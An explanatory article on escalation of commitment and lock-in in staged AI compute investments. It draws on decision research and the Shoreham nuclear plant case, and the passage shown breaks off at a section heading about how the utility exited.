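# Escalation of commitment and lock-in from staged AI compute investments

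## What are staged compute investments, and what does lock-in mean?

A staged compute investment is a purchase of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) made in successive commitments, with the buyer deciding after each one whether to make the next. Computing power, or "compute", comes from specialised chips that run by the thousand in data centres. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. Buying in stages lets a developer learn something before it spends more, but it may not leave the developer free to slow down or stop. This matters for AI safety because some of the people placing the orders think AI should advance more slowly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Two months later, the company was preparing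 to sell shares to the public, partly to finance Claude's further development, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### What developers buy, and why they order early

Developers need compute mainly for training runs, which produce new models, and for serving, also called inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Both can use the same machines, and Anthropic manages its compute as one pool. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9bn, including $2.4bn for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude made up at least $5.9bn.

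AI chips need a building and electricity. New data centres can also need grid connections, network upgrades and extra power generation, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Often no single company supplies all of this. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide the property, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors include late power connections and shortages of chips and equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a report by Fortune.

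A developer has to order compute long before it knows how much it will need. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5bn of short-term compute at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A developer that orders too much has to pay for the hardware before the revenue arrives. Anthropic has told investors that future demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A company selling its shares benefits if investors believe that forecast. The expensive short-term purchases suggest that the forecast held for 2026, but they are weak evidence about demand in 2033, when some of the contracts end.

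Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft has grown in steps. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30bn of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The first part would be up to one gigawatt, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to buy at least $44.9bn. A single agreement can also have stages. Nscale, another supplier, bills Anthropic only as it delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it. But Anthropic can cancel only in limited cases, so staged delivery doesn't by itself give the buyer a new decision at each stage.

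### The case for committing in parts

Management scholars were arguing for staged commitment long before AI data centres existed. James Brian Quinn studied how ten major corporations changed their strategies and called the pattern he found "logical incrementalism", first in a 1978 article and then in a book, *Strategies for Change* (1980). *Managing strategies incrementally* (Quinn, 1982) describes how a strategy emerged as a series of deliberate internal decisions interacted with outside events and slowly changed what top managers thought made sense. The executives he studied seldom settled on a complete strategy and then carried it out.

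Quinn thought moving in steps was good practice as well as common practice. The reasons in Quinn's *Managing Strategic Change* (1980) include getting better information, reducing uncertainty as the company learns from its surroundings, handling the different lead times of the parts of a large decision, and not building momentum too early in a direction that may turn out wrong. *Strategy Safari* (Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel, 2020) reprints Quinn's practical advice. Managers should start by generating options while "purposively avoiding irreversible commitments", keep their commitments tentative until they know more, and hold spare resources for events nobody can predict.

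The advice applies fairly well to data centres. A developer could first secure land and a grid connection, since those take a long time to get and cost comparatively little. It could then delay ordering chips, the expensive part, until sales of its latest model gave it some idea of demand.

Later research offers some support for this. *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility* (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Moon and others, which found that companies whose management groups disagreed more also invested in smaller steps and were slower to escalate their commitment to particular projects. But the disagreement itself may slow escalation, with the small steps merely a sign of it. The paper also cites a study by Belderbos and others, in which companies expanding into uncertain foreign markets committed resources gradually to avoid committing too much to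 a poor option. The original evidence is also open to question, because much of it came from interviews with executives, and the strategy scholar Gerry Johnson warned that managers who profess logical incrementalism do not necessarily practise it.

### What each step leaves behind

One of Quinn's stated reasons for moving incrementally is to build psychological commitment among the people who must carry the strategy out. By the time a strategy takes clear shape, Quinn wrote in a passage that Mintzberg and colleagues quote, successful managers "have built a momentum and psychological commitment" to it. Quinn counted this as a benefit, and it does help get things done, but the same momentum makes a staged strategy harder to stop later. Quinn saw part of the danger and told executives to start unsettling a new consensus almost as soon as they had reached it, though Quinn conceded that this is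 "most difficult".

Starting cautiously does not guarantee protection against lock-in either. Mintzberg and colleagues summarise a study by Robert Miles of three American tobacco companies, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Liggett and Myers, as they moved into other businesses. All three began with small ventures close to what they already did. Miles judged those first choices appropriate to what the companies knew at the time, but found that the choices later limited the strategies open to the companies.

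A step in a compute programme can change a developer's circumstances as well as its state of mind. It may leave a half-built site that is worth little unless someone finishes it, or a minimum payment that falls due whatever happens. Suppliers can also become shareholders. Alongside the Azure deal of November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, pledged up to $10bn. Nvidia and Anthropic also agreed to work together on adapting the chips and the Claude models to each other. Work of that sort gives Nvidia's chips an advantage over a rival's in the next order that they did not have in the first. A developer can spend money to limit this effect, as Anthropic has done by writing software that spreads its work across four families of chips.

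The worry is that each stage makes the next one harder to refuse, so a developer that is formally free to choose has fewer real options at each decision. Several different things can keep a project going, so judging whether this has happened requires precise terms.

### Sunk cost, exit cost, escalation, path dependence and lock-in

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. Since it is gone whether the project continues or stops, it gives no reason to prefer either.

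An exit cost is what a party will have to pay or lose if it stops. Examples are a termination charge and the sum due under a take-or-pay contract, in which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the service. Anthropic's agreement with Google works like a take-or-pay contract. CNA reports that Anthropic must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, comes much closer to allowing free exit, because either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A sensible decision takes exit costs into account because they are still to come and depend on the choice.

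Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe decision makers who feel they have invested too much to quit. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, explains how escalation can reinforce itself. Someone who has lost money can often hope to recover it by committing more to the same course, and if that also fails, there is a larger loss to recover.

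Most researchers treat escalation as a mistake. Sleesman (2012) counts it among the most robust and costly decision errors in the study of organisations. But not everyone accepts that continued spending proves an error. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model of repeated funding decisions in which investment ran past the point where benefits equal costs, although nobody in the model had made a decision error. To tell whether a company's managers judged badly when they kept spending, an outsider also has to know what they expected to gain and what they would have lost by stopping.

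Path dependence is a process in which early choices narrow later ones through self-reinforcing effects. Heracleous and colleagues quote the economist David Teece and his co-authors, who wrote that where a firm can go is "a function of where it has been". This can happen even when nothing is failing. The tobacco companies were path dependent, and so is a developer whose engineers know one make of chip best.

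Lock-in is a state in which leaving costs so much that the alternatives are in practice closed. Path dependence can lead to it gradually, but a single contract with a heavy termination charge can create it immediately. Everyday usage and some research blur the distinction between lock-in and escalation. Staw, for example, writes of people becoming "locked into a costly course of action", but a manager who stays only to recoup a loss could leave at no charge. That manager is escalating but is not locked in, in the sense used here.

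### A worked example

Suppose a developer has spent an unrecoverable $10bn on a data-centre site. Finishing it will cost $6bn more, but demand is weaker than expected, so the finished site will return only $5bn. Should the developer finish it?

The two choices can differ only in what happens from now on. Finishing brings in $5bn and costs $6bn, a loss of $1bn. The result of stopping depends on the contracts. The table gives the gain or loss from today, in billions of dollars.

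| | Stop | Finish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit is free | 0 | −1 | Stop |
| Exit carries a $3bn termination charge | −3 | −1 | Finish |

Including the $10bn lowers every figure by the same amount, so it doesn't change the better choice in either row. With free exit, the developer loses $10bn by stopping and $11bn by continuing, so stopping is still better. With the termination charge, it loses $13bn by stopping and $11bn by continuing, so continuing is still better.

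If the future return is R, the cost of finishing is F and the exit cost is X, then finishing yields R − F and stopping yields −X. Finishing is therefore better whenever X is greater than F − R. Here F − R is $1bn, so any termination charge above that makes finishing the better choice. A take-or-pay contract can have the same effect. If the developer has already promised a supplier $3bn of the remaining $6bn, payable whether or not the work goes ahead, stopping again costs $3bn, compared with a net $1bn for finishing.

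Two developers may both finish a project for different reasons. The first could stop for free but finishes because it cannot bear to write off $10bn. This is escalation, and it costs the developer $1bn. The second would have to pay $3bn to stop, so it saves $2bn by finishing at a loss of $1bn. This is a rational response to lock-in. The two projects look the same from the outside, but better judgement would help only the first developer, while the second needs a cheaper way to exit. The second developer may have made a mistake earlier, when it signed the contract, but the termination charge may have bought it a lower price or faster delivery.

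A third reason to finish is that the return might be higher than $5bn. If the developer expects $8bn, finishing gains $2bn and is the right choice even if exit is free. The project as a whole still loses money, with $16bn spent for $8bn back, but the decision should depend only on the future return on future spending. Northcraft (1986) observes that when early costs are large, a small sum spent on finishing often yields a large return, even if that return never recovers the original outlay.

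The example is hard to apply because the return is a forecast, often made by people who want to continue, while the $10bn and the $3bn are in the accounts and the contracts. In the free-exit case, raising the estimated return from $5bn to a little over $6bn is enough to change the right decision from stopping to continuing. The spreadsheet can look the same whether the company is making a reasonable bet on growing demand or using a hopeful forecast to justify escalation.

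Actual sums are far larger than those in the example. Observer reports that in November 2026 Anthropic alone disclosed $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7bn due by the end of September 2027.

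## Why do people put more money into a failing course?

If a developer could leave a project at no cost but finishes it because it has already spent $10bn on it, it is making a mistake that simple subtraction would reveal. Psychologists have tried since the 1970s to explain this mistake and find out how common it is. Most of their evidence comes from short experiments in which people allocate imaginary money. They still disagree about the explanation, and researchers who recently repeated the best-known experiment got different results from the original.

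### Staw's experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, argued that managers may respond to a bad investment result by committing more, although most people would expect them to change course. Staw tested this on 240 business students in a role-playing exercise about a company whose income was falling. The company had $10m to spend on developing the products of one of its two divisions, Consumer or Industrial. The students then saw how both divisions had performed over the next five years and divided another $20m between them. Staw measured how much of the $20m went to the division that had received the first $10m.

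Staw varied who made the first choice and how it turned out. Some students chose the first division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had chosen it. Some students then saw figures in which the chosen division returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest saw the opposite. Both versions used the same numbers with the division names swapped, so a preference for consumer or industrial products could not explain the results.

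Students gave more money to the division chosen earlier if they had chosen it themselves, and more if it had done badly. Each effect was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary), according to *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025). The effect of each factor also depended on the other. Students who had picked the division themselves and then seen it fail gave the most. This interaction was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in what students gave, compared with about 6% for personal responsibility and 7% for good or bad results.

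The design is persuasive because it compares two kinds of student who saw the same accounts. If the figures were a good reason to rescue the failing division, they were a good reason for everyone. But a student who picked the Consumer division presumably saw some promise in it, and might still have seen it after five poor years. A student who inherited the choice may have preferred the other division from the start. Some of the extra money could therefore reflect an honest difference of opinion. That would not explain why people gave more after failure than after success, so the case for escalation depends heavily on the effect of bad results.

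The students also had to spend the whole $20m on one division or the other, so the experiment measured which division they preferred, not whether they would have kept the money if allowed to.

### Competing explanations

Staw explained escalation as self-justification. A bad result threatens a manager's belief in their own competence, and cutting the project's funds would mean admitting a mistake. Adding money lets the manager keep believing the first decision was right, and might even make the project succeed. If self-justification drives escalation, replacing the manager should reduce it, even if the project and its accounts stay the same.

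Some evidence from real organisations fits that prediction. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that changing the decision maker and monitoring more closely both weakened escalation in commercial lending. However, some lenders avoided the extra scrutiny by resisting a downgrade of the borrower's risk rating, and then escalated their commitment to that borrower. Similarly, *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites research in which people rated employees too favourably if they had been responsible for hiring them.

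Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers an explanation that doesn't involve pride. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who feels they have already lost a lot will therefore take a poor gamble for a chance to break even.

Suppose a company has lost $10bn on a project. It can stop and accept the loss, or spend another $2bn for a 15% chance of recovering the whole $12bn and an 85% chance of recovering nothing. The extra $2bn brings back only $1.8bn on average, so it is a bad investment. Suppose also, for illustration, that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. With sums in billions, the pain of stopping is √10, or about 3.16. The expected pain of continuing is 0.85 × √12, or about 2.94, so continuing feels better.

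The answer changes if the manager treats the $10bn as gone and counts gains and losses from today. Stopping scores zero. Continuing offers a 15% chance of gaining $10bn and an 85% chance of losing $2bn. If pleasure in gains also follows the square root, this scores 0.15 × √10 − 0.85 × √2, or about −0.73, so the manager stops. Prospect theory therefore predicts that how a company presents its losses will affect the decision. It also predicts that a new manager who still counts from the original starting point will gamble as the old one did, whereas self-justification predicts that the new manager will be more willing to stop.

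People may instead keep investing because they want to finish what they have started, and want this more as the end approaches. If so, their decision depends on the share of the work already done, and the sum already spent has no effect of its own. The results of many studies fit either explanation. Garland and Conlon (1998) point out that in many earlier experiments, and in most real-life case studies, projects that had used more of their budget were also closer to completion. A researcher can separate the two effects by describing one project that has already used a lot of money but has barely begun, and another that has used little but is nearly complete.

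Finishing can also be the right decision, since a small final expense often brings in a large return. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, modelled how money already spent changes the expected rate of return on the money still to be spent. Near the end of a project, a manager therefore often has both an urge to finish and a good financial reason to do so, and an observer can't tell which one led to the decision. Following the urge loses money when the finished project will be worth less than the cost of its last stage.

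Goltz, in *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment*, attributes escalation to the decision maker's past experience. People whose investments have paid off irregularly, with losses before many of the gains, learn to keep investing after a loss, while people whose investments have always paid off notice the first loss as a change. The two groups should therefore react differently to the same failing project, even if they have spent the same amount and bear the same responsibility for it. By this account, executives whose risky investments have eventually paid off would be poorly prepared for one that won't.

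More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and evidence for one is rarely evidence against the others. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports an experiment with 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary. People with nothing to justify also escalated, which counts against self-justification as the only cause.

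### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) found no escalation even where Staw had found the most, among people responsible for a choice that had gone badly. Participants who tend to dwell on threats or to attribute events to outside forces reduced the failing division's funds, while those with the opposite tendencies split the money about evenly. The experiment did not include Staw's other conditions, so it could not show whether people with no responsibility for the choice would have given even less.

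Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the whole design with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more participants than in the original. They found no escalation. Being responsible for the first choice had no detectable effect, either by itself or in combination with bad results. Participants gave more to the division that was doing well. This is the opposite of Staw's result, in which students gave more to the division that was doing badly, although the paper describes the two findings as consistent.

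Staw asked the students who made the first choice to explain it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish experiment because it was not part of the hypothesis and because writing about a choice may improve people's memory of the information. But a written defence might also strengthen people's need to justify themselves, so leaving it out could have weakened the effect the researchers were looking for.

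The replication by Dhanda and colleagues stayed closer to the original. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to look for a favourable result afterwards. They analysed answers from 400 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The table shows the average amount of the $20m, in millions of dollars, that went to the division chosen the first time.

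| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad results | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility had an effect close in size to the one in Staw's original study. People gave more to a division they had chosen themselves, whether it had done well or badly. But bad results reduced the sums people gave, with or without that responsibility, whereas Staw had found that bad results increased them. The interaction between responsibility and results also disappeared. Choosing the division added $2.47m after good results and only $1.42m after bad ones, although self-justification should matter most after a failure. Even the people responsible for a failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

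Dhanda and colleagues call this partial support for Staw. People favored their own earlier choice, which could equally come from pride or from having liked that division all along. The results did not support Staw's more surprising claim that bad news makes people spend more.

Schultze and Schulz-Hardt published another replication of *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in 2022, testing whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation. FORRT's online atlas of replications classes the outcome as mixed. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence of an effect that holds over time. This matters for companies that hope to stop escalation by appointing a new manager, because the new manager soon has a record to defend too.

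Reviews of the published research are more favourable. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis that compares the supposed causes of escalation. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, the meta-analysis covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already put more money and time into a project. This finding concerns how much someone has spent, so unlike Staw's claim, it could be true even if personal responsibility made no difference. It is also open to the objection that spending and completion tend to rise together, so people may be responding to how close the project is to being finished.

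The pooled result of a meta-analysis will be too large if researchers publish the experiments that find escalation but not the others. Preregistered replications avoid much of this problem, which is a reason to give a few of them more weight than their number suggests.

In other experiments, some people do stick with what they have worked for. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a plainly better one. Most switched, but 23% kept the first lottery, which was an error whatever their appetite for risk. About a third of the effect came from the general tendency to overvalue what one already owns, and the rest was consistent with a reluctance to waste the effort.

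### Dry wells and unclear news

Sunk costs don't always lead people to invest more, even in oil exploration, where each well is expensive and a company that has drilled several dry ones has a large loss to recover. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which a company had already drilled between one and four dry wells. The geologists became less willing to fund further drilling as the number of dry wells increased, although each one added to the sunk cost.

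A dry well costs money, but it is also evidence that the next well is less likely to find oil. For the geologists, that evidence seems to have outweighed any wish to recover the money. Many sunk-cost experiments describe money already spent without making it so clear that the chance of success has fallen. The geologists were also professionals who knew how to read the evidence. Their answers suggest that people can quit when each failure is clear evidence about the next attempt, though they, too, were responding to hypothetical scenarios.

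Business results are seldom so clear. A new product that sells badly may be a bad product, or its customers may need another year to discover it. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many supposed cases of escalation are dilemmas of this kind. The managers face ambiguous feedback, and carrying on is sensible under some reasonable readings of it. The decision looks foolish only after the project fails. On this view, a critic who calls the decision an error has to show that the evidence was already clear when the managers made it.

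Staw raised this problem in 1981, asking whether escalation is a real error of judgement or a label observers apply once they know the outcome. The experiments partly resolve it. Participants who chose the first division and participants who inherited it saw equally ambiguous figures, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the first group gave more money. But people who start with different opinions can reasonably read the same ambiguous figures differently, and the person who chose a project is likely to have thought best of it.

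Bowen and Radzicki's *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (1991) develops the argument with a computer model based on Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. In the model, managers help create the news they receive about a project, and they have to decide what it means. The model tracks the expected benefits and costs of both completing the project and stopping it.

The benefits of stopping are easy to forget. The earlier worked example compared R − F, the return from finishing less its cost, with −X, the exit cost. If stopping also brings a benefit B, such as money or staff freed for something better, it yields B − X, and finishing is better only if R − F is greater than B − X. In that example, the $3bn termination charge made finishing better by $2bn. If stopping would free engineers for work worth $2.5bn, stopping becomes better by $0.5bn. A manager who leaves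 B out of the comparison will carry on too long, even without pride or fear of loss.

A disappointing AI model, like a product that sells badly and unlike a dry well, can have several explanations. More compute may no longer improve models much, the developer may have made a mistake in training, or the model may have needed still more compute. The last explanation would be a reason to order more. The developer's leaders could therefore take the bad result seriously and still spend more, but they could also choose that explanation because it spares them from cancelling.

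### Observers trust people who persist

A leader may also benefit from persisting, even when it doesn't help the project. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) got this idea in *Staying the Course* from executives they taught, who vigorously defended their decisions to carry on. The executives said that breaking a commitment does political damage, especially in diplomacy, and that the standard calculation leaves this out.

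In the first experiment, 429 participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better product. Some read that the executive spent the money to finish development anyway, and the others read that the executive abandoned the project to limit the losses. Participants rated the executive who finished as having more integrity and more goodwill towards others, but saw less difference in ability. People seem to have taken persistence as a sign of good character more than of good judgement.

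In a second experiment, 602 participants received a small sum of money and could send part of it to someone who had faced the same decision about the product. The researchers tripled the amount sent, so sending money paid off if the recipient returned enough of it. Participants sent an average of 60% of their money to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had quit. The recipients were fictitious, so the difference could only come from what participants believed about the decision.

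A third experiment, with 1,589 participants, suggests that the trust had some basis. People who chose to persist planned to return 35% of the money they received, compared with 31% for people who chose to quit. But participants were no more likely to persist when they knew that someone would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' expectations so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. The result is also consistent with reputation having little to do with the choice. The sums were small and the players met only once, so the experiments provide little evidence about companies that deal with each other for years.

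Umphres (2020), an earlier dissertation by one of the same researchers, found that people rated decision makers who escalated after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. The pattern reversed when there had been no prior investment, so observers were rewarding loyalty to an earlier decision rather than spending in general.

If this holds for executives, a leader's interest can differ from the company's. Finishing a project at a loss of $1bn is a mistake for the company, but the leader who does it may keep the confidence of staff, investors and suppliers. Some of that confidence is also worth money to the company, because a supplier may offer better terms to a customer who has never cancelled an order. That gain should count as part of the project's future return, but the leader's wish to look steadfast should not. Training in how to treat sunk costs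 would do little here, since the leader may already understand them. Dorison and colleagues conclude that organisations need to let people change course without losing their reputation.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

Participants in most of these experiments risked nothing, which may have changed how they behaved. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people favoured the project that had already received money when given traditional imaginary scenarios, but did the opposite in a task that measured their actual behaviour. Because the effect reversed when the method changed, it is a poor basis for estimating how a chief executive will treat a contract worth billions of dollars.

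Most studies also examine a single decision, as *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* points out, although managers often face a series of decisions about the same project. AI developers, for example, place new orders while still paying for old ones. A person who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly has more chances to learn from a mistake, but also has more past decisions to defend. Staw's students made at most two decisions in one sitting, so they had little opportunity to learn from a mistake or build up a record to defend.

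Executives do know far more about their business than students know about an invented company, just as the geologists knew more about oil. Whether this knowledge protects them from escalating probably depends on how informative the results are. Expertise helps a driller interpret a dry well, but when a result is ambiguous, an executive may only use expertise to find a convincing explanation for it.

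People tend to favour a project they chose themselves, and this modest finding is the one that best applies to AI compute investments. It appeared in Staw's experiment and in the American replication, though not in the Polish one, and the bank lending study found something similar among professionals at work. The size of the effect does not carry over, because nobody has measured it for decisions this large. The claim that failure itself makes people spend more does not carry over either, since the two full replications found the reverse.

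The experiments also provide little evidence about decisions made by more than one person. Sleesman and colleagues, quoted by Dorison and colleagues, concluded that researchers had emphasised psychology and the features of projects "at the expense of social and structural factors". A chief executive who orders more compute has to deal with a board, lenders and partners, any of whom may want the project to continue for their own reasons.

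A larger compute order after a disappointing model is weak evidence of escalation by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the people who placed the earlier orders kept raising their forecasts to justify the next order, and an informed newcomer with the same figures would have cut that order.

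## How do whole organisations become unable to stop a large project?

A large project can continue after the people who started it have left or lost faith in it, because by then lenders, contractors, employees and politicians may depend on it. According to Winch's *Escalation in major projects* (2013), Staw saw the limits of laboratory experiments and turned to real projects. He and Jerry Ross studied a world's fair in *Expo 86* (1986), then a nuclear power plant that cost more than $5bn and never opened, in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993).

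### Four kinds of pressure

Ross and Staw, as summarised by Radzicki and colleagues, describe four groups of forces that keep a project going. Project forces are the economics of the project, such as the size of the possible payoff. Psychological forces lead decision makers to misread the evidence, for example because they want to justify an earlier choice. Social forces come from other people's opinions, as when a leader carries on to save face. Structural forces are political and competitive pressures that constrain the whole organisation, whatever any one manager believes.

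Their main claim is that the main reason a project continues changes as it ages. The project begins because it looks worthwhile. When bad news arrives, psychological and social forces keep its backers committed, and later the structural forces can become the main reason it continues. Winch links this change to the growing sum invested, since the more an organisation has put into a project, the more it loses by cancelling.

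If this is right, the remedy depends on the project's age. Replacing the manager might stop a young project. In an older project, a new manager would face the same creditors and contracts as the previous one, and might have good reasons to carry on, because many of the structural forces are costs of stopping.

### Shoreham, from $75m to $5.6bn

In April 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), which supplied electricity to the suburbs east of New York City, announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore. The table shows how the plant's estimated cost grew. Most of the figures come from the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) and an appeals court ruling by Justice Yesawich (1987). The 1976 figure is from the magazine *Rain* (1977), the late 1977 figure from the National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction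 Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980), and the 1980 figure from a newspaper report by Mazza (1980).

| Date | Estimated total cost | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1965 | $65m to $75m | LILCO announced the plant |
| 1967 | $124m | It chose a 540-megawatt reactor, to open in 1973 |
| 1969 | $217m or $261m | It switched to an 820-megawatt reactor, to open in 1975 |
| 1973 | $560m | Construction began, with opening planned for 1977 |
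| 1976 | $969m | The opening date had slipped to 1979 |
| Late 1977 | $1.19bn | Consultants had criticised the leadership of the site |
| October 1978 | $1.34bn | Hiring more workers had failed to speed up construction |
| April 1980 | $2.2bn | The state regulator was investigating LILCO's management |
| End of 1984 | $3.87bn | The backup generators had failed and the county opposed the plant |
| Final cost | $5.6bn | The plant never sold any electricity |

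The Comptroller gives the lower figure for 1969 and the National Regulatory Research Institute the higher one. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation, but US consumer prices rose only about 3.4-fold between 1965 and 1985, while the plant's cost rose about 75-fold.

### Why LILCO kept building

At first LILCO had ordinary commercial reasons to build. Demand for electricity was growing, and the company expected a larger reactor to be more economical. But in 1968, according to Yesawich, its vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the project because the regulatory and economic outlook was poor. The board approved the larger reactor instead. Waiting would have cost fairly little, since construction was still five years away.

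Personal ties may also have mattered. An executive vice-president recommended the engineering firm Stone and Webster, whose representative was the executive's son-in-law. The firm received a large contract without the board approval that LILCO's policy required. The contract was cost-plus, meaning that LILCO repaid the firm's costs and added a fee. The National Regulatory Research Institute found that such contracts gave builders little incentive to work efficiently. Utilities used cost-plus contracts because safety rules changed so often that nobody could specify a nuclear plant in advance.

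LILCO did stop once. In August 1971, two weeks after a federal court made the Atomic Energy Commission subject to a new environmental law, LILCO told Stone and Webster to halt engineering and purchasing. The engineering was 55% complete, and LILCO had meant to reach 80% without interruption. When work on the plans resumed in September 1972, the engineers were new and less experienced, and LILCO had lost its priority with suppliers. It had not studied whether a halt was wise, and it did not use the time to update the designs to meet new rules. A halt can be worth the expense if the company learns something that improves its next decision, but LILCO learned little from this one.

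By 1976 LILCO had plenty of evidence of trouble on the site. A task force took over part of the reactor building and greatly sped up pipe installation through careful scheduling and close supervision. LILCO disbanded it in December, and within a month progress was slower than before the task force began. A survey in 1977 found that workers spent 42% of their time waiting and 21% on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5% for direct work. LILCO responded by hiring a "human wave" of extra workers for a site that was already too crowded. This is the clearest example of escalation in the case, because LILCO expanded a failing approach after seeing a better one succeed.

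LILCO blamed much of the extra cost on regulators. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* reports the company's complaint that changing rules forced it to add and alter equipment inside an already crowded containment structure. Yesawich adds that LILCO had helped cause the crowding by enlarging the reactor without enlarging the secondary containment area around it. Both explanations are probably partly right, since nuclear costs were rising across the country and Shoreham was also a badly run site.

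Underestimating costs can keep a project going even if its managers ignore sunk costs. Suppose a finished plant will be worth $2bn and the company expects to build it for $0.5bn. It spends that sum, then finds that it needs another $1bn. Finishing still appears to gain $1bn, so it continues. After spending the $1bn, it finds that it needs a further $1.5bn. Finishing still appears to gain $0.5bn, so it continues again. Even if the third forecast is correct, the company will have spent $3bn on a plant worth $2bn.

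Each decision in this example was right if the forecast was right. The mistake was believing the second forecast without allowing for the error in the first. At Shoreham the estimate rose at every revision, which should have made LILCO's managers suspicious of the next one. But the National Regulatory Research Institute points out that revisions to safety rules kept changing what utilities had to build, so their estimators gained little experience they could use to correct their errors.

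### Regulators, lenders and customers

LILCO was a regulated monopoly. New York's Public Service Commission set its prices to cover its reasonable costs plus a return on its investment. Under this system, a utility that overspends can hope to recover the money later. The National Regulatory Research Institute thought that tying revenue to spending gave utilities too little reason to control costs. It doubted that they were still deliberately overbuilding to earn more, because their profits had stayed flat while interest costs rose.

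LILCO also wanted customers to help pay for the plant before it opened. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate quoted in News 12's *Power of the People*, recalled that the company was "constantly asking for rate increases" to fund construction. In May 1983 it requested another $366m a year, assuming Shoreham would be in service during the year ending in April 1985, according to a court record on Leagle. LILCO therefore had a strong financial reason to get the plant running, even after it had become a bad investment.

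Borrowing added to the pressure. Each delay meant more interest, and carrying costs eventually made up $2bn of the $5.6bn. Lenders also wanted the plant finished, because income from it would help LILCO repay them. Abandonment was under discussion by 1983, when Coopers & Lybrand's *An Evaluation of the Long Island Lighting Company's Economic Analysis* reviewed LILCO's study of what abandonment would cost. Major construction was complete by then. The further spending needed to open the plant was small compared with what LILCO had already spent, so even a moderate chance of a licence could justify going on.

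The regulator tried to make LILCO bear the cost of its mistakes. It opened an investigation in 1979, and in December 1985 it barred the company from charging customers for about $1.4bn of the plant's cost. It had announced a slightly lower figure in June, when it said that no US regulator had ever disallowed so much for a power plant (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The penalty may have taught other utilities to be careful, but it came too late to prevent the waste at Shoreham. It also gave LILCO no reason to stop, because the company would lose that money whether or not the plant opened.

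In August 1985 LILCO ran the Shoreham reactor at up to 5% of its power, although it still lacked a full operating licence. According to the New York State Comptroller, managers thought they would probably get the licence and that waiting would only add to the cost. The short test contaminated the fuel and parts of the plant with radioactivity, which permanently raised the cost of closing Shoreham because the plant would have to be decontaminated. Decommissioning later cost $181.5m, and disposing of the fuel cost another $115m.

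### How LILCO got out

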